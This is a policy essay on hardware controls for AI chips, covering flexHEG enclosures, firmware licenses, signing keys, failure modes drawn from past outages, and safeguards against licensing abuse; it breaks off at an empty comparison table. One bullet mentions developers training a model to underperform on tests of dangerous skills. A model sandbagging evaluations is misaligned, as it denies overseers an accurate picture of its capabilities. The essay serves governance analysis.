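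The enclosure keeps the owner from reaching the hardware inside. One version has a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and sensors detect the electrical change if someone cuts it. The system then erases its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip, for example with a surge of voltage. The tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A cheaper enclosure would only show signs of tampering, which is enough if inspectors visit. Either kind has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat for each Nvidia B200.

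In the strongest design, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which might be part of the network card. It can encrypt the traffic, sign statements about the chip's work or block work that breaks a rule. It could, for instance, count the operations behind a trained model:

1. Each AI chip restarts to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets a counter to zero.
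2. The counter adds up the operations the chip performs.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches a list of every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving guarantee processor merges this list with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip.
5. At the end, a guarantee processor adds up the list and signs a statement that the total is below the limit.

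Listing each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the second's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of 3,000. A list for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data such chips exchange.

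The list includes every flexHEG chip that contributed, which ordinary attestation cannot guarantee, but a developer could still bring in the results of earlier training disguised as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect outside data or that the system hold it back for months. If each run could use at most 10^26 operations and had to wait three months for the previous run's results, a developer who chained ten runs together would wait a total of 27 months.

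The guarantee processor does not depend on the AI chip's firmware being trustworthy, so in principle the buyer of a closed chip like the H20 could keep it behind an open gatekeeper that blocks unexpected messages. This would stop the chip from openly reporting its location, but it would not reliably stop an off command hidden in ordinary data, because the gatekeeper would have no known pattern to check for.

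### What flexHEG's designers have not solved

Petrie and Aarne divide the remaining engineering into four projects and estimate the work in each:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows tampering | 2–10 |
| Trustworthy guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Accurate record of a chip's operations | About 24 |
| Automatic checks on that record | 14 or more |

FlexHEG's proponents expect the whole effort to cost between $10 million and $100 million. They wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the biggest data-center projects. Adding flexHEG to existing machines might take two to four years if all went well. Chips with flexHEG built in would displace those without it in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after a maker starts work. A prototype project that began by 2024 used off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit, but did not aim to meet all the security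 requirements.

More money would not necessarily solve the other problems that the three parts of the report list:

- States can probably break into the best enclosures available today, and nobody knows what this would cost per chip.
- A guarantee processor cannot see what people do with a result. Searching for software flaws looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.
- Nobody can yet define many safety properties of AI models precisely enough for a chip to check them.
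- Developers might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous skills, and detecting this without exposing the model's details is very difficult.
- Chips without flexHEG remain outside the system.
- Designers don't know how to guarantee that future updates will respect today's limits.

The last problem affects even a perfectly built flexHEG device, because an update can replace the rules it enforces.

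### Who holds the firmware-signing key

Today only the maker signs firmware. This is the quickest way to repair a flaw, but the company, a thief with its key, or a government that can give it orders could add a kill switch to chips already sold. If Nvidia published all of the H20's firmware, a Chinese auditor might confirm that the current version has no kill switch, but not that the next version won't have one. An owner who controls installation can at least read an update and refuse it, but loses that protection if the chip stops working until it is updated.

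FlexHEG would instead let agreed parties, such as several governments, sign updates together. Petrie and Aarne would require more signatures for a new version of the whole system than for a small change to one setting. But signers add protection only if each one reads the source, compiles it and compares the result with the file to be signed. If they all accept the maker's word, the chip effectively still has one signer. An update could also change who may sign the next one, so a large enough group could permanently exclude the others.

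Aarne and Petrie describe a basic arrangement in which every major state or bloc has to approve new rules, and each version expires after a set period, such as three months. One state could then stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign, as with jointly signed licenses, so the arrangement lets a smaller group extend the existing version. But a state that could extend it alone could secretly do so for its own data centers while its rivals moved to stricter rules.

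Requiring unanimity can also leave a flaw unfixed. A state that discovers a way around the rules could refuse to sign the repair and become the only one able to evade them. A maker with sole control of the key would not face that veto.

If nobody can update the firmware, nobody can add a kill switch later, but every mistake is permanent. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch game console. Nvidia had built that code permanently into the chip, so consoles already sold stayed vulnerable. A mistake in an AI chip's controls could leave a smuggler's chips unrestricted for as long as they worked, or stop an honest owner's chips with no way to restart them.

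Dalrymple originally proposed a compromise in which a permanent bottom layer of firmware would accept new rules but reject any requiring the chip to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions most likely can't do this. Designers would have to define terms like "backdoor" and "kill switch" in a formal language and get the permanent layer right the first time. The people who control the rules might also decline to limit their own power.

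Aarne and Petrie concluded that the best way to keep chips from forcing owners to report is to let owners choose whether to update, and to use flexHEG mainly for verification. The signers could then offer new rules but not impose them, and the chip would show a verifier which version it was running. Governments would have to deal with anyone who refused, as they do under an ordinary treaty. During the transition, they warn, a state could delay its own update until its rivals had installed theirs, and for that time it alone could break the new rules.

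## What do added layers do to complexity and reliability?

FlexHEG is the most elaborate of the chip controls, but most of the others also add at least one new check, so the 2015 critics' objection to complexity still applies. Added complexity can harm chips in three ways. New code gives attackers more to attack. New parts can break by accident, and a chip that needs all of them stops when any one fails. Many chips also run the same code, so one mistake in it can stop them all at once.

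### More code to attack

The danger from new code depends more on who can send it data and what it can reach than on its length. A cap made by burning fuses accepts no input, and a clamp-on power meter runs no code on the chip. Petrie's license check reads one short file that the owner loads, so an outsider would have to get a malicious file past the owner. A location check is exposed to more people because it answers messages from a network. In its strongest form, FlexHEG's guarantee processor handles everything that enters or leaves the chip, so a flaw there could expose the owner's data.

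Defenders such as Baker and colleagues reply that some of these features are already common in AI chips. This answers the concern for secure boot and signature checking, which engineers have tested for years. But the usage meter, the record of used licenses and the circuit that halts the chip are new, and a fault in any of them could stop the chip.

### Checks in series

Suppose a data center depends on five shared services, each available 99.9% of the time, and work stops if any of them fails. If they fail independently, the chance that all five are working at a given moment is:

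0.999^5 ≈ 0.995

The data center is therefore available 99.5% of the time and loses about 3.6 hours a month. With only one such service, it would lose 44 minutes.

A check inside every chip has to be far more reliable than that. At 99.9%, about 100 chips in a cluster of 100,000 would be out of action at any moment, and an ordinary training run needs all its chips at once. Suppose instead that a license check wrongly fails once per 100,000 chip-months (a chip-month is one chip running for one month). The chance that it stops at least one of the 100,000 chips in a given month is:

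1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

Large clusters already fail much more often than the imagined license check would. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is one every three hours, or one per 69 chip-months, about 1,400 times the rate of the license check. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Meta still kept the cluster doing useful work more than 90% of the time, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

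Bigger clusters fail more often still. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) puts it at one every 18 minutes, or about 2,400 a month. One wrongful license failure a month would be negligible by comparison. The license check would have to fail about once per 4,000 chip-months to add 1% to the total.

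Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting the whole cluster takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. They then divided the cluster into groups that each train a copy of the model. Only the group with a broken chip has to restart, which raised useful training time to 80%. The same arrangement would limit the damage if a license failed on one chip.

The way a chip fails also matters. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, the Meta team's software handled most faults automatically, but 37 interruptions involving corrupted numbers took hours or days to trace to seven servers. A chip with a license problem should therefore stop with a clear error message rather than slow down. *MCCL* (2026) describes parts that keep working at reduced speed as a harder problem than parts that stop. In a training run, every other chip would have to wait for the slow one.

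Petrie's design puts thousands of security blocks on each chip. Ansari counts this redundancy against attack as the design's strength, and calls flexHEG's guarantee processor a single point of failure. But the chip needs every block, so a wrongful failure in one can stop the whole chip. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would have a billion blocks. If each block wrongly failed once in 100,000 months, the cluster would have 10,000 failures a month, or about one every four minutes. Designers could let a chip work around a few dead blocks, but an attacker would then have fewer blocks to defeat.

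### When every chip fails at once

These calculations assume that chips fail independently. Average availability does not reflect how disruptive a shared fault can be. If a fault stops every chip for four hours once a year, each chip is still available 99.95% of the time, but during those four hours no other chip is running to take over the work.

Mobile phone networks were disrupted on 6 December 2018 because a security certificate had expired in two versions of the software that manages phones' data connections, according to Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018). In Britain, the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, according to Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019). Engineers needed about 12 hours just to find a fix.

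SoftBank detected the same fault in Japan nine minutes after the certificate expired. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) says that every Ericsson packet switch at the company's Tokyo and Osaka centers malfunctioned, which took down its 4G service nationwide for almost four and a half hours. Having a second center gave no protection because both ran the same software. Carriers in 11 countries had the same trouble.

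The software had worked for nine months before the certificate expired. Ofcom judged O2's testing robust but found that it wasn't designed to catch this kind of error. Ericsson had not told O2 that the certificate was a risk. Anyone testing a chip license would need to set the chip's clock or meter forward and see what happens when each allowance and certificate runs out.

SoftBank recovered by reverting to an older version of the software. Rollback protection would prevent this on a licensed chip, so the maker would first have to re-sign the old code under a new version number.

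The security company CrowdStrike caused a larger failure on 19 July 2024. It sent customers a data file that made its program try to read the 21st value in a list of 20, which crashed Windows. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had crashed 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The Stack reported grounded flights and cancelled cancer operations. Ten days later, about 99% of the program's installations were back online.

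CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that several layers of testing missed the error. The program that checked new files assumed that 21 values would be available. The test files accepted anything in the 21st position, so the tests never required that value to be read. The layers looked independent, but none of them checked whether the 21st value was available. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages and letting customers decide when to install them.

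The faulty file contained configuration data, not program code. A license is also data, so a badly formed one could crash the checking program and disable a cluster even if the owner inspects every firmware update.

A license fault could cause a large outage even if it affected few chips, because one AI data center can serve a great many customers. CrowdStrike's file reached less than 1% of Windows machines, and the harm came from what those machines were used for. Still, a license fault would leave most computers, phones and cars running, since few chips would need the controls, as their defenders point out. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that advanced data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

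### Microsoft's 2026 certificate expiry

Microsoft had to replace the 2011 certificates behind Secure Boot, its version of the start-up check, on Windows PCs around the world. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* lists the first expiry as 24 June 2026. Microsoft avoided Ericsson's problem by letting PCs keep running after the old certificates expire. A PC without the new certificates "will still start and operate normally", according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026).

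Microsoft also replaced the certificates gradually. A PC received new ones automatically only after it had shown enough signs that the update would succeed (Pureinfotech, *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates*, 2026). Some older PCs still had trouble, and in July Microsoft blocked the update where it was failing (Collins, *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, 2026).

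The last major Secure Boot certificate expired on 19 October. Five days later, *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that PCs without the replacement certificates still started but no longer received security patches for the start-up process. These PCs may also miss updates to the list of start-up programs that Secure Boot must reject, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears*. Microsoft kept the machines running and accepted that some would become less secure.

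### Failing open and failing closed

When a control mechanism breaks, a chip can fail open and keep working, or fail closed and stop. Microsoft's PCs failed open, while Ericsson's switches failed closed. Expiring licenses can't simply follow Microsoft's approach, because a chip that keeps working indefinitely after its license expires isn't under control.

A chip that fails open is more reliable because it keeps running after an accidental fault in the control mechanism, but its owner can also escape the rule by breaking the mechanism. Failing closed is more secure against the owner because the chip shuts down instead. However, a saboteur could then stop a rival's chips by blocking the delivery of licenses, without stealing a key.

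| Mechanism | What happens if it breaks |
|---|---|
| Fixed cap made with fuses | Nothing needs to work after manufacture |
| Offline license | The chip stops |
| Workload report or location check | The chip works, but the verifier gets no report |
| Meter outside the chip | The chip works, but readings are missing |
| FlexHEG processor between chip and network | The chip is cut off |
| FlexHEG tamper response | The system erases its keys and may destroy the chip |

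Reporting mechanisms largely avoid the conflict. If a report is missing, the verifier can ask the owner why or send an inspector while the chip keeps working. A person then decides whether the cause was smuggling or a fault such as a broken cable. This takes longer than an automatic stop, but the delay is usually acceptable when enforcing a rule against smuggling.

A tamper response is the hardest layer to make safe, because nobody can undo it. If false triggers occurred once per 100,000 chip-months, a 100,000-chip cluster would lose about one chip a month. But if a cooling failure set off the sensors in every enclosure, the owner could lose the whole cluster.

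### Making a closed failure less damaging

A grace period lets a chip run for a while after its license expires. It should be longer than the time needed to repair a serious fault. One day would barely have covered O2's outage, and CrowdStrike's customers took ten days to bring 99% of installations back. With a ten-day grace period, a chip on an 18-day license could run for 28 days after its owner lost approval. For the regulator, this is the same as issuing a 28-day license. The owner benefits only if the chip gives a warning on day 18, which leaves time to act. A grace period also doesn't help if the checking program crashes.

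Staggered expiry limits how many chips a failed renewal can stop at once. If licenses for 100,000 chips expire evenly over 18 days, about 5,600 run out each day, so the owner would discover a problem while most chips were still running. But a training run that needs every chip would stop as soon as the first license expired. Licenses for chips working on the same job, or in the same group of a divided cluster, should therefore expire together, and licenses for different jobs should expire on different days. If licenses count clock cycles, their expiry times spread out as chips do different amounts of work. A single certificate inside the firmware would bring back Ericsson's problem, because every copy would expire at the same moment.

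Data centers already keep spare chips. Salpekar and colleagues found that requesting replacements from Meta's internal cloud could take up to five minutes, so they kept a few GPUs on standby. Standby chips would also need valid licenses, and they would not help if they had the same firmware fault as the chips they were replacing. An owner could reduce that risk by keeping some chips on the previous approved firmware until the new version had run reliably, if the regulator accepted both versions.

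Spare licenses protect against an outage at the licensor, but they slow revocation. Petrie's random-number design rules them out. At Meta's failure rate, a run on 100,000 chips would need about 80 recoveries a day, and without spares, any recovery that restarted a chip would have to wait for the licensor.

Regulators could exempt hospitals and other critical services by giving their chips permanent licenses. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attacks on chip controls could do significant harm if AI comes to run essential services, and the cancelled operations in 2024 show that an accident could too. Exempting only the chips in hospital buildings would leave out hospitals that rent computing from a cloud company, so some exempt chips would have to be in ordinary data centers.

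Exempt chips would also be the most valuable to steal. If 1% of a million H100s were exempt, those 10,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, three times the threshold at which the European Union imposes extra duties on AI developers. The regulator could reduce this danger by exempting chips only in fixed sets, which would be a small burden for most hospitals.

### Layers that back each other up

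Baker and colleagues argue that more layers can make verification more dependable. They describe six, including chip features, outside sensors and whistleblower programs, and expect that a full version of each could check compliance by itself. If one breaks, the others still provide evidence. By contrast, if a chip must pass five checks before it runs, a failure in any one of them stops it.

Whether six layers help or hurt depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose that each catches a violation 70% of the time and wrongly accuses an honest data center 1% of the time, and that their errors are independent. These figures are only for illustration:

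| Rule for acting | Violations caught | Honest data centers wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one alarm | 99.9% | 5.9% |
| At least two alarms | 98.9% | 0.15% |
| All six alarms | 11.8% | One in a trillion |

If any single layer can shut down a data center, each new layer adds another way for an honest owner to lose service. Waiting for a second alarm cuts wrongful accusations about fortyfold and misses only 1% more violations. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification mechanisms that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

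The calculation fails if layers share a weakness. Location checks and workload reports do, because both rely on the chip's private key. A power meter and a whistleblower have much less in common, so one would probably still work if the other failed. But Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the chip features and outside devices until much more research is done. For now, most of the backup would have to come from whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work, and nobody knows how reliably these would catch a violation.

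## What would stop the authority behind a mechanism from abusing it?

A chip control can work as its designers intended and still harm an honest owner. A chip can verify cryptographically that the licensor signed a license, but not why the licensor signed one company's license and ignored another's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that governments could use control over chips to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule. O'Gara and colleagues reply that such governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much chip controls would add. That is a fair point about surveillance, but far fewer governments have the power to stop computers in another country.

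### Refusing or delaying a license

A licensor can punish a country, a company or a critic by refusing to sign a licence, without breaking into anything. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling and calls it political rather than technical, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them.

American export licensing shows how permission can become a bargaining tool. A 2025 deal gave the US government a share of the revenue from Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). An export license covers a sale, so the government loses most of its leverage once the chips arrive. If chips needed renewed licenses to keep running, it could reopen the bargain every few weeks with customers who had already paid. Hoefer observed in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that the United States was entering a period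 of transactional, country-by-country diplomacy over AI. License renewals would be an obvious thing to offer or withhold in such talks.

A licensor can also disguise a refusal as a delay. S&P Global (2026) reported concern in April about staff shortages in US export control, and a licensor with a real backlog could easily blame that backlog for a deliberate delay. Suppose a chip's license lasts 18 days and each renewal arrives ten days late. It then works for 18 days out of every 28, so the owner loses 36% of the chip's computing time without ever receiving a refusal.

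The danger of abuse is greatest when the licensor can treat owners differently. Petrie and colleagues note that if every chip enforces the same rule, whoever writes the rule can't easily single out one owner. Aarne and Petrie describe a compromise in which a chip locks unless it is close to an authorized landmark server. The server's operator can decide where chips work but can't choose which ones work there. But even a uniform rule can target someone. Aarne and Petrie's example is a rule that slows a type of chip or model used mainly by one state.

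### Widening the question

A reporting rule can grow after owners have accepted it. The original text of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Select Committee on China, defined a chip security mechanism as any software, firmware, hardware or physical "security mechanism". The bill's main requirement concerned location, but the definition didn't mention it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* pointed out that the bill also ordered officials to consider mechanisms that check a chip's workload. According to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), the March 2026 version still called for an assessment of possible future enhancements. An assessment doesn't oblige anyone to build anything, but a new reporting requirement is easier to add once chips already have a way to report.

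The consequences of failing a location check can also become more severe. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that new AI chips should have to prove their location to work. Under that rule, an owner whose network failed would lose the use of the chips.

Some critics expect chip controls to lead to general surveillance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that chips that examine computations for malicious use would contain at least a government-mandated security vulnerability, and at worst a backdoor for watching all AI computing done on them. The warning is reasonable for a chip that inspects its owner's work, but it doesn't apply to a timed reply, which contains nothing about the workload. A government could still move from timed replies to inspection through a series of small changes.

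### Exploiting compliance data

Information collected to check compliance with a rule is also useful to spies and competitors. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on United Nations teams inspecting Iraq's weapons programs. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could likewise hide espionage or sabotage functions in network taps and sensors. They propose limiting how much data these devices can send out. Keeping the devices offline also stops anyone from commanding many of them at once.

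Officials could also misuse data they collected lawfully, for example by telling a domestic company when a foreign rival starts a large training run. O'Gara and colleagues add that leaks could speed up the race to build powerful AI, because developers would copy one another's breakthroughs. Even the fear of leaks might make them hurry.

Chipmakers could also exploit a control. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that companies might use one to enforce their own terms of service. They note that some customers have trained AI on large numbers of Nvidia's cheaper gaming cards, in breach of its terms. They offer such enforcement as a reason for chipmakers to adopt controls, but customers would see a dominant seller using a security feature to charge them more.

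Trade groups have focused on how the Chip Security Act would look abroad. TechNet raised concerns about data sovereignty (a country's authority over data within its borders). ITI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a tracking mandate would give the impression of deepening US government control and push foreign customers towards other suppliers. ITI, whose members would have to comply, calls allies' existing worries about American technology unfounded, so its concern is lost sales rather than actual misuse.

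### Dividing the decision

Requiring several signatures makes a licensing key harder to steal, but it prevents abuse only if the signers have opposed interests. Three agencies of one government might all agree to pressure the same foreign company.

Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a license signed by any one of several major states, so an owner's chips would stop only if all of them refused to sign. If the signers were the United States, the European Union and China, the United States could not shut down a Chinese company's chips, because China would sign for them. For the same reason, the arrangement could not enforce American export controls against China. It suits a treaty that keeps chips from terrorists or other parties that every signer distrusts. Ansari found that proposals for sharing the power to disable chips were still conceptual.

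Another safeguard is to separate verification from enforcement, because an inspector who can't impose penalties has less power to demand favours. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, checks whether states are complying with nuclear rules but refers apparent violations to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

Baker and colleagues describe a way to license chips that would let the verifier see every license but not refuse any. The developer approves licenses using a small, known group of its own chips, and the verifier monitors all communication with that group. A saboteur could still cut off the supply of licenses by destroying the approving chips, so the developer would keep backups in secure places.

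Separation lets others examine the evidence before anyone acts on a verifier's accusation, though the verifier could still make a false one. If the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose asking first for an explanation and then, if necessary, conducting a focused investigation. More intrusive checks, a temporary pause or partial penalties would come only later.

### Making abuse visible

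A public log of every license and rule change would expose secret favours. Web browsers already rely on similar logs to reveal wrongly issued website certificates. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single hash represents the whole log. Altering an old entry changes that final hash. A chip could reject any license that came without proof of its place in the log. For a log of 20 million licenses, the proof would need about 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

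A refused license, however, leaves no entry in the log. Owners therefore need to be able to log dated requests so that outsiders can compare waiting times. Suppose that 5% of renewals are late for innocent reasons, independently of one another. The chance that at least five of an owner's 20 renewals are late is then about 0.26%. One such record would justify an inquiry but wouldn't prove misconduct, since about one in 400 owners would have one by chance. The log could identify owners by code numbers to avoid publishing a list of who has which chips, but auditors would need the names to see whether the late renewals belonged to critics or rivals.

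Like the proposed logs of police decryption, a license log does nothing to restrain a government that abuses its power openly.

### Limits the authority cannot lift

Hardware can make some abuses impossible, as a cap made with fuses does. For flexHEG devices, Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline of permitted uses, which they compare to a bill of rights. If the current rules expired, a chip in a small cluster with a slow outside connection could still run anything. Work that the authorities had once approved, such as answering questions with a model judged safe, could also stay permitted forever. A hospital caught in a diplomatic dispute would then keep using its existing AI system.

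Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions. RAND's licensing scheme has a much lower floor. Ansari reports that a chip without a valid license would fall to 1% of its performance. At that speed, 100,000 chips would do as much arithmetic as 1,000 normal ones, too little to keep most large services running.

A ratchet, which only lets rules become looser, would prevent officials from widening a reporting duty through an update. Letting owners decline updates would too. But either measure would also prevent governments from adding a limit after discovering a new danger, and owners who can decline updates could refuse security fixes.

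Laws can forbid what the hardware would allow. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the Chip Security Act as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process, which normally means notice and a fair hearing. That prohibition would protect owners better than the June 2026 wording.

An expiry date makes lawmakers vote again if they want to keep a power, but it doesn't guarantee that the power will end. Congress renewed Section 702, a surveillance authority with an expiry date, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. O'Gara and colleagues recommend reviewing chip rules at least once a year, but a review changes nothing unless someone acts on it. A licensing law also needs a plan for when it lapses, because chips will still require licenses to work. The law could make the licensor issue permanent ones before then.

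### Appeals and coverage

O'Gara and colleagues list court review as a safeguard, along with public consultation, whistleblower protection and public reporting. American export law makes court review difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the law that normally lets people challenge an agency's action as arbitrary. Constitutional claims are still possible, and a company can appeal within the Commerce Department, but an internal appeal leaves the decision with the department that made it. If Congress put chip licensing under the same act, it would have to add a right to appeal to the courts.

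An appeal also has to be decided before the license expires. Otherwise, a company whose chips stop in 18 days could go out of business before a court ruled. Licenses could continue automatically until the case ended, unless the government persuaded a judge that there was an immediate danger. This would put the burden of proof on the government rather than the chips' owner.

Restricting coverage to very large clusters protects people who own only a few chips. Baker and colleagues set the threshold at thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and say hundreds of thousands might be practical. O'Gara and colleagues would exempt gaming cards, and raise the possibility of monitoring only where there is a risk of catastrophe or a threat to national security. They accept that the rules may have to cover cheaper hardware if it becomes able to train dangerous models.

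Small users lose much of this protection if they rent their computing power. *The Closing Window* recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and giving them cloud access instead, because a few large data centers are easier to track. A government could then pressure a cloud company to cut off a critic, because the company would depend on that government for its licenses. A rule against cutting off individual customers without a court order would reduce that danger.

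### Who must be trusted

In each design, an owner depends on someone whose honesty the chip cannot check:

| Design | Who must be trusted | What that party could do if dishonest | Would the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap made with fuses | Chipmaker | Add a hidden function as well as the cap | Probably not, though the owner can measure the cap |
| Offline license with one signer | Licensor | Refuse, delay or attach conditions | Yes, but the motive may be unclear |
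| Workload report from a protected area of the chip | Chipmaker | Certify false reports for a favoured rival | Probably not |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whoever chooses the question | Ask for an answer that exposes a secret | Yes, if the owner examines the question before answering |
| Location check | Operator of the landmark and records | Falsely report a missing chip, or share the records | A false report, once someone acts on it; sharing, probably not |
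| Meter outside the chip | Whoever holds the readings | Search them for business secrets | Probably not |
| Open firmware with one signer | Holder of the signing key | Sign a harmful update | Yes, if the owner can inspect it before installing it |
| FlexHEG with joint updates | The states that sign | Agree on a rule that harms one owner or country | Yes, but the owner may be unable to refuse |

Fixed caps, zero-knowledge proofs and simple outside meters reduce the trust an owner needs, because none of them gives a regulator a way to stop a working chip. FlexHEG and jointly signed licenses divide trust among governments, which protects an owner only while at least one government with a veto is willing to use it. A license with one signer mostly shifts trust from the owner to the regulator. The regulator no longer has to believe the owner's promises, but the owner has to trust the regulator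 to keep signing. Workload reports and location checks also shift trust, to the chipmaker and whoever keeps the records.

Owners are least likely to notice misuse of data that has already left their control. A log of licenses would not reveal it, and owners can't complain to a court about harm they don't know about. The verifier can limit the damage by storing less data, for example by keeping only the country from each location check.

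## How do the designs fare on the tests written for the encryption debate?

After more than two decades of argument over key escrow, several groups wrote tests for judging any proposal to give governments access. They had phones and messages in mind, but most of the tests would suit any product feature a government wants. Applying them to AI chips shows which questions about a proposal have been answered and which still need evidence.

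### Four ways to judge a proposal

*Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, contains the broadest set of questions. The eight questions cover effectiveness, security, privacy, commerce, cost, law, other countries and oversight. The committee was not asked to review particular designs, but it used three to develop and test the questions. It set no pass mark and wrote that a flaw does not necessarily rule out a proposal. The closest it came to a minimum standard was its view that an approach nobody can show to be effective probably deserves no further attention.

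The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019) does set minimum conditions. Its working group included former FBI and NSA officials, privacy advocates, and two signers of the 2015 report, Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest. They agreed on eight principles, including that a means of opening one phone must not help to open others, and that each use must leave a record the phone's owner eventually sees. The group also wrote nine scenarios, such as a corrupt employee or a suspect who disables the mechanism. For each, it asked whether an attacker could compromise a phone and how many others would be exposed.

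The group found common ground partly by narrowing the subject. It considered only phones that police physically hold, with the escrowed key stored on the phone itself. For messages in transit, it could not identify any reasonably promising approach.

In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, Levy and Robinson (2018), two technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, set six limits on what officials should ask for. They accepted that police would not always get access, and called key escrow under a government's global control "catastrophically dumb". Under their principles, a company employee would have to take part in every request, and the trust between the company and its users should not fundamentally change. The British government uses these principles to frame its dealings with companies, according to *Written testimony of Chloe Squires, Director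 National Security, Home Office*.

Levy and Robinson gave an example that they thought could meet these limits. A messaging company would add the police to a suspect's group chat and suppress the usual notice. An international coalition objected in an open letter, reproduced in Privacy International's *Ghosts in Your Machine* (2019), that this would seriously threaten cybersecurity and human rights. An app that hides a participant from its user seems to change the user's trust in the company. Broad principles leave room for such disagreement, especially when the people who want access also interpret the principles.

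The National Academies considered a vague proposal hard, and sometimes impossible, to assess. Abelson and colleagues had gone further in 2015, urging legislators to reject any proposal that came without concrete technical requirements and answers on questions such as jurisdiction. They wanted anyone proposing a rule to publish the requirements first, so that outsiders could look for weaknesses and hidden costs.

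### What carries over to AI chips

The questions about effectiveness, security, cost, commerce, other countries and oversight apply to chip controls with little change, and so does the proportionality test. Levy and Robinson would allow access only when it is the least intrusive way to proceed. By that standard, a regulator that needs to know only which country a chip is in should not ask what the chip is computing.

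The rules about reading messages mostly don't apply to chip controls. A license or a cap doesn't need safeguards that limit a search to the content named in a warrant or protect the people a suspect writes to. Network taps are an exception because they copy a developer's data. With the other designs, the privacy question mainly concerns business records, and the main threat to owners' liberty is that someone could stop their chips.

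Some safeguards have to be reversed for chip licenses. Levy and Robinson wanted a person involved in every request because that limits how often police can use their access. A million chips might need 20 million licenses a year. If a person spent one minute on each, the work would take 333,000 hours, or about 170 full-time employees, and a staff shortage would stop honest owners' chips. The equivalent safeguard is to renew licenses automatically and require a named official to approve each refusal.

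The Carnegie group did not pursue phone access through software updates, partly because people who distrust updates might stop installing them and miss security repairs. This concern also matters for chips, because Petrie's firmware license would reach existing chips through an update. Supporters of update-based access replied that nobody had evidence of users behaving this way, and there is no comparable evidence about data centers.

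### What the frameworks leave out

None of the frameworks has a separate test for availability. The National Academies use "reliability" to mean how reliably police get access, not how reliably the phone works. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace group mentioned interference with a device's normal functions only as a reason to exclude laptops and other computers. Yet the most likely harm to the owner of a licensed chip may be that it stops working when it shouldn't.

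The tests only partly cover revocation. The National Academies would ask whether a stolen credential can be cancelled. A chip regulator may also need to withdraw permission it properly granted, after the chip has been resold. Police access to phones has no close equivalent, because a search is a single event.

The frameworks cover users who evade the mechanism. The National Academies framework includes how easily the mechanism can be disabled or bypassed under effectiveness, and the Carnegie scenarios include a suspect who tries to evade it. But with AI chips, the main attacker is the owner, who may have thousands of identical chips to practise on. A test for chips therefore needs to estimate how much it would cost to defeat the first chip and each one after it.

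### A license and a cap compared

The table applies the National Academies' eight questions and the three additions to two designs, a license and a cap. The license is Petrie's 2024 firmware version with room to record 100 used licenses. The cap permanently limits the link between chips to a speed like the H800's, which the maker sets by leaving out circuits or burning fuses. "Missing" marks evidence that a decision would need.

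| Question | Firmware license | Fixed interconnect cap |
|---|---|---|
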